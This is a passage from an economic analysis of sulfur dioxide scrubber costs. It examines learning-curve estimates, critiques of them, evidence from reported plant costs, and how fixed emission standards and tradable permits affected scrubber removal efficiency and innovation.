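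The scrubber data seem to have roughly that shape. IEAGHG found that a curve that starts nearly flat and then steepens fits the five points better than a straight line. A more flexible curve will almost always fit five points better, so the improved fit is weak evidence by itself, but the cost increases before 1976 make the shape more believable. The report's explanation is that utilities installed first-generation scrubbers quickly to comply with the new rules, so they had little time to learn from one plant before ordering the next. If that is right, a mandate with tight deadlines can add a lot of capacity before it produces much learning, and the early buyers pay for the mistakes.

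In its projections for plants that capture carbon dioxide, the same team calculated how the starting point affects the learning rate. For a coal plant, the learning rate for capital cost was 2.1 percent if learning began after the first 5 GW and 1.3 percent if it began with the first plant. But the total saving by 100 GW was slightly larger with the lower rate, at 10.1 percent compared with 9.1 percent. Growing from 5 GW to 100 GW takes 4.3 doublings, while growing from a single plant of about 0.5 GW takes 7.6, so an earlier start spreads a similar saving over more doublings. Anyone who applies a learning rate to another technology therefore has to use the same starting point.

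### Levelling off and forgetting

Rubin and colleagues do not expect the 11 percent rate to last. They cite a 1990 study by the economists Steven Klepper and Elizabeth Graddy, who followed 46 new products from their introduction and found that price declines typically slowed after 30 to 40 years. Scrubbers reached that age in the 2000s, but the fitted data end in 1995, so they don't cover the mature industry.

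Yeh and Rubin describe a similar pattern in aircraft, the field where the formula began. A RAND Corporation study of nine fighter models found that learning slowed after about 125 planes. Extending the curve from the hundredth plane to the thousandth would have given an error of about 25 percent.

Costs can also go back up when production stops. Lockheed cut output of its TriStar airliner in late 1975 and laid off many experienced workers, and the cost of each plane later rose above its price. The learning-curve formula can't represent this increase, because cumulative capacity never goes down. Orders for scrubbers depended on changing laws, so the industry faced the same risk.

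### Nordhaus's objection

These problems all concern how well the curve measures the decline in cost. A more basic problem is that even a perfect fit would not show that building more of something makes it cheaper, as the economist William Nordhaus argues in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2011).

Suppose scrubber capacity grows at a steady rate g, so that after t years x = x₀·e^(gt). Suppose also that the cost falls at a steady rate h for reasons unrelated to capacity, such as better alloys from the chemical industry, so that y = y₀·e^(−ht). The first equation gives t = ln(x/x₀)/g. Putting this into the second gives:

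y = y₀·(x/x₀)^(−h/g)

This is a learning curve with b = h/g. The regression will fit it with an R² of 1, even though nobody learned anything from building scrubbers. If h is 3 percent a year and g is 20 percent, b is 0.15 and the apparent learning rate is 1 − 2^(−0.15), or about 10 percent. At 20 percent growth, capacity doubles about every three and a half years, and the cost drops by about 10 percent in that time regardless of what anyone builds. Modest assumptions are thus enough to produce nearly the whole scrubber result without any learning.

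If real learning happens as well, the cost falls at the rate h + b·g, and the regression returns b + h/g. It overstates learning and gives no sign of by how much. Nordhaus's full model adds the response of buyers, who purchase more as the price falls. If demand would grow at rate z with no change in price, and each 1 percent drop in price raises it by a further ε percent, the regression returns:

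(h + b·z) / (z + ε·h)

Nordhaus works through a typical industry with ε = 1, z = 4 percent a year and h = 1 percent a year. With no learning, the fitted exponent is 0.2, which is also the exponent IEAGHG reports for scrubbers. With a true exponent of 0.25, the fitted exponent is 0.4, so a learning rate of 16 percent is estimated as 24 percent.

The simpler version is probably the better guide for scrubbers, because utilities bought them mainly when a rule left no cheaper option, and a lower price brought in few extra buyers. Witajewski-Baltvilks and colleagues, in *Bending the learning curve*, name two main biases in estimated learning rates: falling costs may themselves cause capacity to grow, and the curve may omit something important that affects costs. The first bias is less of a worry for scrubbers because government regulation created the market. It is still possible, though, since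 EPA could only require equipment that had been "adequately demonstrated" at a reasonable cost. The second bias remains a serious problem.

The most obvious omitted cause is research. Rubin and colleagues say that cumulative capacity is a surrogate for all the knowledge gained from running scrubbers and from research and development, and they credit sustained research programs with many of the improvements that lowered costs. Their 11 percent figure therefore includes whatever EPA's test facility at Shawnee contributed, so it can't by itself show that regulation, rather than research funding, made scrubbers cheaper.

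Some economists add research spending to the formula as a second variable. Yeh and Rubin discuss a British study of twelve ways of generating electricity, in which research generally lowered costs more than added capacity did. They explain that such results are fragile because companies seldom disclose their research spending, and because research and sales tend to rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate in a regression. With only five scrubber costs, there would be almost no data left to test a model with an extra variable.

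Nordhaus shows how unstable the estimates can be. He estimated b for 34 American industries, once with cumulative output alone and once with a separate time trend for other kinds of progress. If the method were reliable, the two sets of estimates would be correlated, but their correlation was only 0.009. With output alone, only 4 of the 34 estimates fell in the plausible range between 0 and 0.5. Wright devised the formula for one model of airplane, not whole industries, so it may work better for a single technology with a fixed design standard. But nobody can confirm that for scrubbers from the curve alone.

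Better data could show whether learning or unrelated progress lowered the cost. Scrubber capacity grew in bursts as one country after another passed its laws. Learning should have made the cost drop quickly during the bursts and stall between them, while unrelated progress should have lowered it steadily over time. Five estimates over nineteen years are too few to show which happened.

Witajewski-Baltvilks and colleagues report modelers' reply that a forecast needs only the correlation, whatever its cause. This is fair as long as growth continues as before, but it fails for someone deciding whether to impose a mandate, because a mandate changes the growth rate. Suppose that in the earlier example a new rule raises g from 20 to 40 percent a year. The fitted curve, with its b of 0.15, predicts that costs will fall by 6 percent a year, taking a $254 scrubber to about $139 in ten years. If the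 true cause was unrelated progress at 3 percent a year, the cost will be about $188, the same as without the rule.

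## Checking the curve against plants that were built and run

American utilities report to the federal government what they spend on building and running their scrubbers, and economists have used those reports to check the learning curve. The reports are much messier than the design studies, but they record real spending. They are fairly good evidence that running costs fell, but weak evidence that construction costs fell steadily. They also show construction costs rising again after the mid-1990s.

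### Scrubbers bought before and after 1990

Scrubbers differ in size and type, so economists usually compare their reported costs using a hedonic model, a regression that relates a product's price to its features. For a scrubber, these features include the volume of gas it treats, the share of SO₂ it removes and whether it is wet or dry. If scrubbers with the same features cost less in later years, the technology has probably improved.

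Bellas (1998), in *Empirical evidence of advances in scrubber technology*, estimated a cost model for American scrubbers installed by 1992 and found no significant technical progress. This fits economic theory, since a plant that already meets a fixed emission limit gains little from a better scrubber. But the design studies for roughly the same years show the cost of a standard scrubber falling by about half. Costs at the plants Bellas studied may still have fallen, because "no significant progress" means only that Bellas could not distinguish a decline from chance.

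The 1990 law gave vendors new reasons to improve their scrubbers, since they could now sell to old plants as well but had to compete with low-sulfur coal. Bellas and Lange (2004), in *The Secondary Benefits of Market-Based Environmental Regulation*, set out to test whether scrubbers had improved as a result. The published version, *Technological Change for Sulfur Dioxide Scrubbers under Market-Based Regulation* (Lange and Bellas, 2005), reports that scrubbers installed under the 1990 law were cheaper to buy and run than older ones. However, this seems to have been a one-time drop in costs.

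A learning curve predicts that costs will fall gradually, so a single drop when a new law takes effect suggests that the law changed what vendors charged or what utilities ordered.

*Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities* (Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues, 2000), a study of the permit market, mentions a 50 percent fall in the cost of scrubbing that EPA had not foreseen. The fall may not reflect cheaper equipment, because the cost of removing a ton of SO₂ also depends on how much a utility uses its scrubber, and utilities were running their scrubbed units more. The researchers put the capital cost of scrubbers added to existing plants at $382 million a year and the running cost at $274 million, so capital accounts for 58 percent of the total. If the utilities treated 30 percent more gas with the same equipment, the capital cost per ton would fall by 23 percent and the total cost per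 ton by 13 percent.

Carlson and colleagues' main estimate of technical change covers 734 generating units that could cut emissions by switching to cleaner coal. Between 1985 and 1995, technical improvements lowered the marginal abatement cost (the cost of removing one more ton) at a typical unit by about $50, and cheaper coal lowered it by another $200. Because the estimate covers coal switching rather than scrubbers, it can't confirm the scrubber learning curve, but it does show that the main alternative to scrubbers was getting cheaper. In the researchers' projection for 2010, scrubbers deliver about 40 percent of the emission reductions and account for 63 percent of the cost. Competition from coal switching gave scrubber vendors a reason to cut their prices whether or not their own costs had fallen.

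### How much vendors could charge

Perino (2010), in *Price Discrimination Based on Downstream Regulation*, tested whether vendors charged higher prices to utilities that needed scrubbers more. The sample was 838 coal boilers built before 1979, none of which was required to have a scrubber. By 1999, 65 of them had one.

The test uses a utility's distance from the Powder River Basin in Wyoming, the source of most cheap low-sulfur coal. Shipping that coal to Pennsylvania costs more than shipping it to Illinois, so a utility in Pennsylvania should be willing to pay more for a scrubber. The vendor's cost of building the scrubber depends little on that distance. If the price still rises with distance, the vendor is probably basing it on what the buyer is willing to pay.

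Prices rose with distance for boilers in the first phase of the permit program. A 1 percent increase in distance was associated with an installation cost about 1.8 percent higher. On average, scrubbers at these boilers cost about three times as much as comparable scrubbers at other boilers. Among boilers outside the program, those under stricter emission limits paid more. Investor-owned utilities paid about 28 percent less in states that were deregulating electricity. In other states, regulators let such utilities earn a return on their investments, so the utilities had less reason to bargain.

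A threefold difference is too large to be entirely profit, since two-thirds of the price would then be extra margin. Perino's cost equation does not include the sulfur content of the coal. Many plants far from Wyoming burn high-sulfur eastern coal, which takes more slurry to treat and leaves more waste to handle, so some of the premium probably paid for additional equipment. The small number of vendors is also weaker evidence of market power than it first appears. Fewer than six were active in an average year between 1969 and 1999, but utilities installed only 205 scrubbers in that period, or fewer than seven a year. With so few orders, few vendors would have been active even if many had bid. The discount in deregulating states is harder to explain by equipment, which suggests that bargaining did affect the price.

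Perino also finds a drop in installation costs from 1992 on, of about 56 percent in the main estimate and 43 to 72 percent depending on which boilers the sample includes. This agrees with Lange and Bellas on the direction and rough timing, but they did not separate boilers in the permit program from the rest. If one group paid a large premium while prices in general were falling, an average over both groups is a poor measure of how costs changed for either group.

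The design studies and the reported costs also differ on when scrubbers became cheaper. Taylor and colleagues find that most of the fall in the design-study estimates came before the 1990 law, whereas the hedonic models show it coming afterwards. Pricing power could explain both results. The 1979 standard required utilities building coal plants to buy scrubbers, so vendors could have kept much of what they saved in the 1980s as experience improved their designs. In the 1990s, once they had to compete with cheap coal, they would have had to pass those savings on. None of these studies tests that explanation directly, but a later one by Bellas and Lange, which Perino cites, found a similar pattern in equipment that collects dust from flue gas. Its operating costs fell while its purchase price rose, as one would expect if vendors were charging more for a better product.

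### Re-estimating the curve with 303 scrubbers

Healey's *Scaling and Cost Dynamics of Pollution Control Technologies* (2013), a report for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, is the broadest check on construction costs. Healey used the reported costs of 303 American scrubbers that entered service between 1969 and 2010, excluding those at plants smaller than 25 MW. He divided each cost by the plant's capacity and compared the resulting cost per megawatt with the amount of scrubbing equipment that utilities had already built.

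Healey repeated the estimate, adjusting costs either for general inflation or by the Handy-Whitman index, which tracks the cost of building electric utility plants. Healey measured experience as either the number of scrubbers built so far or their total capacity in megawatts. The table gives the resulting learning rates.

| Price index | Measure of experience | No other factors | Allowing for plant size | Full model |
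|---|---|---|---|---|
| General inflation | Number of scrubbers | 4.1% | 3.8% | 9% |
| General inflation | Megawatts | −1% | −1.2% | −21% |
| Utility construction costs | Number of scrubbers | 11.7% | 11.4% | – |
| Utility construction costs | Megawatts | 5.9% | 5.1% | – |

Allowing for plant size makes little difference, but the choice of price index makes a large one. An analyst who wants to isolate learning should remove changes in construction costs, because learning how to design scrubbers can't lower the price of steel or welders' wages. On that basis, Healey's highest figure, 11.7 percent, is close to the 11 percent from the design studies. General inflation is the better adjustment for a utility deciding whether it can afford a scrubber, because the utility cares about the whole bill, and by that measure the cost hardly declined.

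The measure of experience matters about as much. Scrubbers quickly grew larger in the 1970s, so total megawatts doubled more times than the number of scrubbers did, and the same fall in cost means a smaller saving per doubling of megawatts. Rubin and colleagues measured experience by capacity, as Healey's megawatt version does, but they used world capacity and Healey used American. The closest comparison with their 11 percent may therefore be 5.9 percent rather than 11.7.

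The full model adds factors such as the coal's sulfur content, material prices, market concentration and whether the plant was already running when the utility added the scrubber. It explains only about 10 percent of the variation in cost. Only two of its twelve variables are statistically significant: whether the scrubber is wet or dry, and how many absorber trains (parallel scrubbing lines) it has for its size. Experience was significant in four of the 26 versions of the regression. Healey concludes that there was essentially no learning effect, and that carbon capture equipment may have little potential for learning either.

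That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The full model's estimate of 9 percent is not significant, so its margin of error includes zero. The margin is equally wide on both sides, so it also includes every rate up to about 18 percent. Healey's data therefore neither rule out nor confirm the 11 percent from the design studies. The estimate of −21 percent deserves little weight because energy prices rose almost in step with total capacity (the correlation was 0.91), and the regression can hardly separate their effects.

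Some of the reported costs are also implausible. For scrubbers built between 1980 and 1998, they range from $67 to more than $2.5 million per megawatt in 1982 dollars. At the lower figure, a scrubber for a 500 MW plant would have cost $33,500. In Perino's sample, the average scrubber cost $77 million, but the reported costs for two boilers were less than $100,000. Even without the highest and lowest tenths of Healey's data, costs for those years range from $26 to $287 per kilowatt, so an 11 percent saving per doubling is easy to miss.

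The evidence is clearer for the 1970s. Costs rose significantly with experience among the 44 scrubbers from 1969 to 1979 that Healey could include. The variables moved together too closely for an exact estimate, but the direction agrees with the early cost increases that Rubin's team described. Healey attributes the rise to utilities moving to large scrubbers too soon. In most energy technologies, manufacturers build many small units before they attempt large ones. But the size of the largest American scrubber rose from about 10 percent to 90 percent of its eventual maximum in only five years, probably because utilities had to match scrubbers to boilers that were already large. Engineers then had to correct their mistakes on full-sized equipment.

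Healey and Perino disagree about whether larger scrubbers cost less per unit of gas treated. Perino's estimates imply that doubling the gas flow raises the installation cost by about 60 percent, which lowers the cost per unit of gas by about 20 percent. Healey finds no significant saving from size. Perino's sample may be better suited to this question because it contains only scrubbers added to old boilers, while Healey's also includes scrubbers built as part of new plants.

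### Costs after 1995

In Healey's data, the average cost per megawatt peaked around 1982, fell until about 1994 and then rose through 2010. The rise appears with all four price indexes Healey tried, though its size varies. In the design studies, the decline in cost had already begun to level off by the mid-1990s.

Utilities built most of the later scrubbers in a rush that began in 2006, after EPA issued the Clean Air Interstate Rule in 2005. The rule required further cuts in SO₂ in the eastern states by 2010 and 2015. Many utilities had to hire from the same small pool of skilled workers. Healey cites a 2007 article in the trade magazine *COALPower* that attributes part of the price increase to shortages of boilermakers and welders.

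Materials and wages explain some of the rise, because nearly all energy technologies became more expensive to build after 2000. They probably don't explain all of it, because scrubber costs still rose after Healey used the Handy-Whitman index to adjust for the general increase in utility construction costs. But a shortage of people who can build scrubbers would raise scrubber prices more than it would raise an index for all utility construction, so labor could account for more of the rise than the adjustment suggests.

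Scrubbers are also harder to install at old plants, where crews have to fit them around ducts and buildings that weren't designed for them. Perino's results suggest that installation costs about 50 percent more at a boiler that is ten years older than an otherwise similar one. This estimate comes from a coefficient on the year the boiler entered service, not the year the scrubber did. Perino describes the coefficient as a 4 percent annual reduction in installation costs, but it doesn't show that scrubbers became cheaper over time.

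A third possibility is that utilities were buying better scrubbers. In Perino's estimates, raising removal from 90 to 95 percent adds about 37 percent to the installation cost. The design studies avoid this problem by fixing removal at 90 percent. Healey's model also includes removal, but the coefficient on removal has the wrong sign and is not significant, so the model probably doesn't correct for quality very well.

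Healey's regressions cannot show how much each of these causes contributed to the rise. Even the largest version, which adds separate terms for individual manufacturers, explains only 30 percent of the variation in cost. Healey attributes most of the rest to conditions at each site that the federal forms do not record, such as the position of the boiler, the local labor market and the distance from suppliers. This is plausible, but it is a guess, and the reporting errors must account for some of the variation too.

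Scrubber capacity grew after 2005, so the learning curve predicts lower costs, but utilities paid more. For forecasting, that error matters more than its cause. The same scrubber might still have cost less than before if built on an easy site with labor and materials at 1995 prices, but few utilities had the chance to buy one on those terms.

### Keeping scrubbers running

The evidence on running costs is better, partly because early scrubbers ran so badly. Acidic liquid corroded the metal, and solids from the slurry hardened inside the equipment, narrowing pipes and blocking nozzles. According to Taylor and colleagues, some utilities had to shut a unit down after a few days and clear it with shovels, jackhammers or dynamite. An expert they interviewed described one utility that regularly took part of its scrubber out of service and overhauled it within 24 hours, with about 40 people on a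 shift replacing nozzles, fan blades and other parts.

Part of the trouble was that utilities put the wrong people in charge of scrubbers. A scrubber is a chemical plant attached to a power station, but in the late 1970s a typical utility assigned it to a mechanical engineer and a crew who also ran the boiler. As utilities came to understand the chemistry, some hired chemical engineers. Others took workers who had been rotating through jobs in the plant, trained them in scrubber chemistry and made them full-time chemical operators.

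Vendors learned from the same problems. They often tried new ideas for the first time in full-scale commercial scrubbers. By 1989, wet scrubbers were far more reliable than the early ones, and Taylor and colleagues consider this improvement a major reason that both construction and running costs fell.

Reliability affects construction costs because a utility that expects breakdowns buys spare equipment. It might install four absorber trains when three could handle all the gas, so that it can clean one while the others keep working. In Perino's estimates, a scrubber with four trains costs about 17 percent more than one with three for the same gas flow, so a utility that trusted its equipment enough to do without the fourth could save about 15 percent.

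This saving also helps explain why regressions on reported costs find so little learning. Healey's full model includes the number of trains as a separate cause of cost. If utilities bought fewer spares because experience had made scrubbers dependable, that saving is a result of learning, but in the model it appears as an effect of the number of trains. In the design studies, it can count as learning. Some of the disagreement between the two methods may therefore come from what each researcher held constant.

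### Running costs at 88 plants

Taylor used the annual reports that power plants file on Form EIA-767 to measure the improvement in running costs. The analysis covers 88 American plants that had run wet limestone scrubbers for at least twelve years without a break. Cost is the adjusted amount each plant spent on operating, maintaining and supervising its scrubber. Experience is the total electricity that all American plants with wet limestone scrubbers had generated up to that point.

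Each time that total doubled, the cost fell to 83 percent of its earlier level, which is a progress ratio of 0.83 and a learning rate of 17 percent. Many industries where government plays a much smaller part have similar rates.

Experience with running scrubbers can keep growing after capacity stops. Suppose utilities built a group of scrubbers, never built another, and ran them at a constant rate. The total electricity generated with scrubbers would double between the second year and the fourth, again by the eighth, and again by the sixteenth. At Taylor's rate, the running cost in the sixteenth year would be 57 percent of its level in the second. A mandate can therefore keep lowering running costs after the construction boom ends, as long as plants keep using the equipment.

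The method has weaknesses. The sample leaves out any plant that abandoned its scrubber after eight bad years. National experience also rises every year, so Nordhaus's objection to learning curves applies here too. But there is also direct evidence of how the savings came about. People in the industry described the changes in staffing and chemistry independently of the regression, and those changes depended on having scrubbers to operate.

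Bellas's 1998 analysis provides a partial check on the curve. It found no significant progress in scrubber technology, but it also found that the cost of operating a given unit tended to fall as the unit got older. One would expect this if operators were learning, because the equipment was already in place. Lange and Bellas found that scrubbers installed under the 1990 law were cheaper to run, which suggests that newer equipment had improved too. All three studies rely on reports from American plants, so they may share any errors in the data.

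The design studies' learning rate for running costs, about 22 percent, measures something different from Taylor's 17 percent, so the one does not confirm the other. The design studies project the cost of running a new standard scrubber and measure experience by world capacity. Taylor measured what existing plants spent as the country gained experience. Better operator training would lower the costs Taylor measured without any change in design, while a design that needed less electricity would lower the projected cost before anyone had built it.

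The two rates also use different units of experience, so one cannot replace the other in a forecast. A 40 percent fall takes about two doublings of world capacity at 22 percent per doubling, or 2.7 doublings of the electricity generated with scrubbers at 17 percent.

Cheaper operation moderately reduces the total cost of scrubbing. In Carlson and colleagues' figures for scrubbers added to old plants, running costs make up 42 percent of the annual total. If those costs fell by 17 percent and capital costs stayed the same, the total would fall by about 7 percent.

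### Which declines are well supported

The fall in running costs has the best support. Plant reports and engineering projections both show it, and interviewees explained how it happened. Popp, who matched patents to individual plants, also found that inventions lowered operating costs. The 17 percent rate is less certain because it comes from one analysis.

The drop in purchase prices after 1990 appears in two separate analyses of reported costs, so it is probably real. It is still unclear whether it came from better technology or from vendors losing some of their pricing power. The difference matters because a government can expect further savings if the technology keeps improving, but not if vendors simply gave up a profit margin, which they can do only once.

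The estimate that construction cost fell steadily by 11 percent per doubling comes from the design studies. Healey's reported costs show a similar decline with one price index and one measure of experience, but not with the others. Engineers probably did learn to build the same scrubber for less between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s. But buyers' costs rose after 1995 while utilities kept adding scrubbers, so it would be a mistake to expect each later doubling to save buyers another 11 percent.

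## Comparing removal efficiency under fixed standards and tradable permits

Scrubbers also became better at removing SO₂, and researchers disagree about whether the fixed standards of the 1970s or the permit market of the 1990s caused the improvement.

### What each kind of rule pays for

Under the 1979 standard, a new plant burning high-sulfur coal had to remove 90 percent of its SO₂. A vendor with a cheaper way to reach 90 percent could sell it to every such plant, but buyers had little reason to pay more for a scrubber that removed 95 percent. Better equipment could also hurt buyers if regulators responded by tightening the standard. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and Popp raises it as a possibility without testing it.

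A permit market puts a price on every ton of SO₂ a plant emits. Suppose a plant would emit 100,000 tons a year without a scrubber, roughly what a 500 MW plant might emit on high-sulfur coal. Raising removal from 90 to 95 percent cuts its emissions from 10,000 tons to 5,000 and saves 5,000 permits. Forecasters expected permits to cost $250 to $350 per ton in the program's first phase and over $500 in the second. At $300, the improvement is worth $1.5 million a year. Actual prices soon fell to about $100, which reduced its value to $500,000.

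The permit market also lets a plant skip the scrubber by burning low-sulfur coal or buying permits. Utilities should therefore buy fewer scrubbers under tradable permits, but the ones they do buy should be better.

### Popp's 180 scrubbers

Popp tested this with Form EIA-767 reports from 1985 to 1997, which covered 193 coal plants with scrubbers. Popp dropped scrubbers rated at 50 percent removal or less, and those whose current rules took effect more than three years after startup. Popp grouped the remaining 180 by the federal rule that applied to them.

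| Rule | Scrubbers | Below 90% | Exactly 90% | Between 90% and 95% | 95% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No federal standard (construction began before August 1971) | 33 | 61% | 6% | 27% | 6% |
| 1971 standard | 80 | 55% | 29% | 9% | 8% |
| 1979 standard | 41 | 39% | 44% | 0% | 17% |
| 1990 permit law | 26 | 4% | 12% | 12% | 73% |

Under the 1979 standard, 44 percent of scrubbers were rated at exactly 90 percent and only 17 percent were rated higher. Of the 16 scrubbers rated lower, 14 were at plants with emissions low enough to qualify for the 70 percent requirement. In the permit group, 73 percent of scrubbers reached at least 95 percent. The yearly averages fit the same pattern, rising under the 1971 standard, staying nearly flat under the 1979 standard and rising again in the 1990s.

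These figures are good evidence that utilities chose scrubbers to suit the rule they faced, but weaker evidence about the effect of permits, because the permit group has only 26 scrubbers and they differ from the rest. Popp put a scrubber in this group only if neither earlier federal standard applied to it, so nearly all must have been added to old plants whose owners could have switched to lower-sulfur coal instead. The owners who still chose a scrubber were probably those with the most SO₂ to remove, and they would have gained most from a high removal rate under any system based on tons emitted. A third of the scrubbers in the first row also exceeded 90 percent without any permit price, possibly because of state and local limits.

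### Turning patents into a stock of knowledge

Popp also wanted to know whether new inventions caused the improvement. A patent takes time to affect the equipment that utilities buy, and it eventually becomes obsolete. Popp therefore combined all past patents into a "stock of knowledge":

K(t) = Σ e^(−β₁s) · (1 − e^(−β₂(s+1))) · PAT(t−s)

Here PAT(t−s) is the number of SO₂ patents granted s years before year t, and the sum runs back to 1900. The first factor shrinks at the decay rate β₁ as a patent ages, and the second grows at the diffusion rate β₂ as the idea spreads. Popp's main version sets β₁ at 0.1 and β₂ at 0.25, so a patent counts for 22 percent of its full weight in the year it is granted, peaks at 48 percent four years later and falls to 13 percent after twenty years. A second stock, built the same way, includes only patents granted from 1990 on, to measure any additional effect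 of the newer ones.

Rules affect both how much people invent and which scrubbers utilities buy, so in a single regression the effect of a rule could look like the effect of patents. Popp therefore ran two regressions. The first predicts each year's stock of knowledge from the federal rules in force, the price of low-sulfur coal, permit prices and a time trend. The second relates each scrubber's removal efficiency to the predicted stock in the year the scrubber started up, controlling for the price of low-sulfur coal, the sulfur content the scrubber was designed for and the limits on the plant.

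In the second regression, a patent from before 1990 raised removal efficiency by about 0.0003 percentage points four years after its grant, which is indistinguishable from zero. A later patent raised it by 0.024 points. At the permit-era rate of 66 patents a year, one year's patents added about 1.6 points.

The older patents had almost no effect on removal, even when Popp allowed for the possibility that utilities had no reason to use them until permits arrived. He did this by slowing both rates so that a patent had its greatest effect after 17 years, which puts the peak for late-1970s patents in the mid-1990s. The effect was still only 0.0011 points for each older patent, compared with 0.042 for each newer one.

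This check is less decisive than it looks. The predicted stock has only one value per year, and Popp's chart shows new scrubbers in only seven years of the 1990s. The post-1990 stock started at zero and grew just as utilities began ordering more effective equipment, so anything else that changed their orders then would look like an effect of new patents. For example, if permits made utilities suddenly start using designs from the 1980s, the regression would probably attribute the improvement to patents from the 1990s.

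The dividing line is also a little early. Because the Patent Office takes time to grant patents, inventors had applied for most of those granted in 1990 and 1991 before Congress passed the permit law in November 1990. Some of these inventors were probably responding to the failed bill of 1987.

### Savings on running costs

Fixed standards did reward cheaper operation, and the older patents clearly lowered operating costs. Popp estimates that each patent from before 1990 saved $4,077 a year in operating and maintenance costs at a scrubber installed four years later, compared with $6,445 for each patent from the 1990s. The average scrubber cost $3.05 million a year to run, so one patent saved 0.1 to 0.2 percent. From 1979 to 1991 there were about 71 patents a year on average. Together, a year's patents would have saved some $290,000, or over 9 percent, though part of that saving only made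 up for older knowledge becoming obsolete.

The saving from older patents appears at every combination of decay and diffusion rates that Popp tried, but the advantage of newer patents disappears when knowledge decays slowly. These data therefore don't establish that permits sped up cost-cutting. Popp found similar results for the cost of installing scrubbers, with smaller savings before 1990, but considered those data less reliable.

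Popp also estimates that a patent from before 1990 saved the industry about $6 million in running costs, compared with roughly $1.5 million of research spending per American patent. The $6 million is probably too high because Popp assumes that all 174 firms in the sample benefited. The regression ties the savings to what engineers knew when each scrubber started up, so a scrubber already in operation would have gained much less from a new patent.

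### Whether 95 percent was already possible

Taylor and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about permits. They find that the best wet scrubbers had reached 95 percent removal by 1989, and that most of the improvement in removal and most of the fall in construction cost came before the 1990 law. Scrubbers had also become more reliable. A study of 111 installations from 1986 to 1988 found that at 70 percent of them, the scrubber accounted for 1 percent or less of the plant's unavailability. Taylor and colleagues argue that fixed standards and public research had already produced a mature technology by the time trading began in 1995.

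They add that trading ended the expected market for dry scrubbers. Demand for wet scrubbers was also lower than vendors had expected, and both vendors and the utilities' research institute cut research on SO₂ control.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each side measured. Popp followed the ratings of the scrubbers utilities installed, while Taylor and colleagues also looked at what the best equipment could do. Both can be right if vendors could supply scrubbers with 95 percent removal by the late 1980s but few utilities wanted them until they had to hold permits. Popp's data support this reading, since 13 of the 121 scrubbers under the 1971 and 1979 standards were rated at 95 percent or more.

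The two accounts conflict over the role of new inventions. If scrubbers that removed 95 percent of sulfur dioxide were available in 1989, a utility could have bought one in 1995 without any patent from the 1990s. Taylor and colleagues have the stronger case, because an achieved removal rate is more direct evidence than a regression based on so few years of data. Permits probably changed which scrubbers utilities ordered more than what engineers knew how to build.

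Even that effect may have depended on a mistaken forecast of permit prices. Perino estimates that the extra five points of removal would add $26 million to the cost of a $70 million scrubber. For the 100,000-ton plant in the example, recovering that cost would take about 10 years with permits at $500, 17 years at $300, and 52 years at $100. Perino's figure may overstate the extra cost, but a utility that ordered its scrubber in the early 1990s, before permit prices fell, had much more reason to pay for high removal than one that ordered later.

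Taylor and colleagues concede that supporters of trading can fairly reply that permits came too late in the scrubber's development to make much difference, and that a younger technology would be a better test. We can't tell from the scrubber record whether permits would make more difference to a younger technology.

Under the national cap, a better scrubber does not reduce the country's total emissions over time unless Congress or EPA lowers the cap. When the scrubber frees 5,000 permits, its owner can sell them to another plant, which then emits 5,000 tons more, or save them for later. Under a fixed standard, a scrubber that beat the requirement would have reduced the total. Popp also argues that the inventions of the 1990s did more for the environment, because society gains from cleaner air while utilities may keep the savings from lower costs. This argument leaves out the effect of the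 cap.

### Cheap coal in place of scrubbers

Most plants in the permit program never bought a scrubber. *The “advancedness” of knowledge in pollution-saving technological change* (Grover, 2012) examined 16,633 declarations in which plant operators reported how they complied between 1996 and 2005. Operators reported switching to lower-sulfur fuel in 19 percent of the declarations and installing scrubbers in less than 2 percent. Eighty-six percent of generating units kept the same strategy for all ten years.

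Counting declarations understates the importance of scrubbers, because one scrubber at a large plant removes a lot of SO₂. Popp cites an estimate by the economist Denny Ellerman and colleagues at MIT that scrubbers accounted for 45 percent of the reductions in 1995 and fuel switching for the other 55 percent.

An employee of a utility in the South told Grover that deep-mined coal cost the company $65 a ton in the late 1990s. Wyoming coal cost $5 a ton at the mine and another $25 to ship. It contains less energy per ton, but even per unit of energy it cost only about half as much. Another employee described burning low-sulfur coal to save up permits for 1.7 to 2 million tons, which would let the company put off buying scrubbers until the technology was "mature", although Taylor and colleagues would say it already was.

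Technology improved under the permit program, but much of the improvement was in mining and transport. Mining companies in the Powder River Basin used trucks that carried 240 tons, and 320 tons at the largest mines. Railroads added second and third tracks and ran trains of over 100 cars. Grover argues that permits sped up a shift to western coal that was already under way, partly because of railroad deregulation. A fixed requirement to install scrubbers would have given utilities far less reason to look for savings in mining and transport.

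### State limits inside the permit program

Some plants had less choice than tradable permits would normally allow, because they still had to meet their state's emission limits. Frey (2008), in *Technology Diffusion and Environmental Regulation*, studied 777 existing generating units that could have added scrubbers between 1990 and 2002, only 42 of which did. Frey used a hazard model to estimate how likely a unit without a scrubber was to add one in a given year, and how that likelihood varied with the unit's features.

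A strict state limit, of 1.2 pounds of SO₂ per million Btu or less, had by far the largest effect on whether a unit added a scrubber. In the basic version of the model, it made a unit about 13 times as likely to add one in any given year. About 7 percent of the units faced such a limit, but they received 13 of the 42 scrubbers. Roughly a quarter of the units under strict limits added a scrubber, compared with 4 percent of the others. Units in the first phase of the permit program were about two and a half times as likely to install one, as were units with the lowest expected installation costs. Distance from the Powder River Basin made no measurable difference, which is surprising given how much transport added to the price of western coal.

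Frey predicts that over ten times as many units would have added scrubbers if every state had set a strict limit. That figure is speculative, since it extrapolates from 13 scrubbers and so many installations would have raised prices. The basic result still complicates the comparison between standards and trading, because a fixed standard may have been the main reason for the 13 installations under strict state limits. Frey nonetheless concludes that the permit law directly caused all 42 installations. Popp's permit group probably includes some of the same scrubbers. Popp's regression controls for state limits, but the simple comparison of 73 percent with 17 percent does not.

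### Incentives to invent in a permit market

The legal scholar David Driesen argues that trading weakens the overall incentive to innovate. As Taylor and colleagues summarize the argument, plants that can cut emissions cheaply have a reason to cut more than their share and sell the spare permits, but plants with high costs have an equal reason to cut less and buy them.

Suppose two plants must each remove 10,000 tons, the first at $100 a ton and the second at $400. Under a fixed standard, an invention that lowers the second plant's cost to $200 a ton saves it $2 million. If that plant can buy permits at $150 a ton instead, the invention is worth nothing to it, because removal would still cost more than a permit. With trading, the first plant removes all 20,000 tons, so an invention that saves it $50 a ton is worth $1 million rather than $500,000. In this example, trading shifts the incentive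 to innovate from the plant with more room for improvement to the plant with less.

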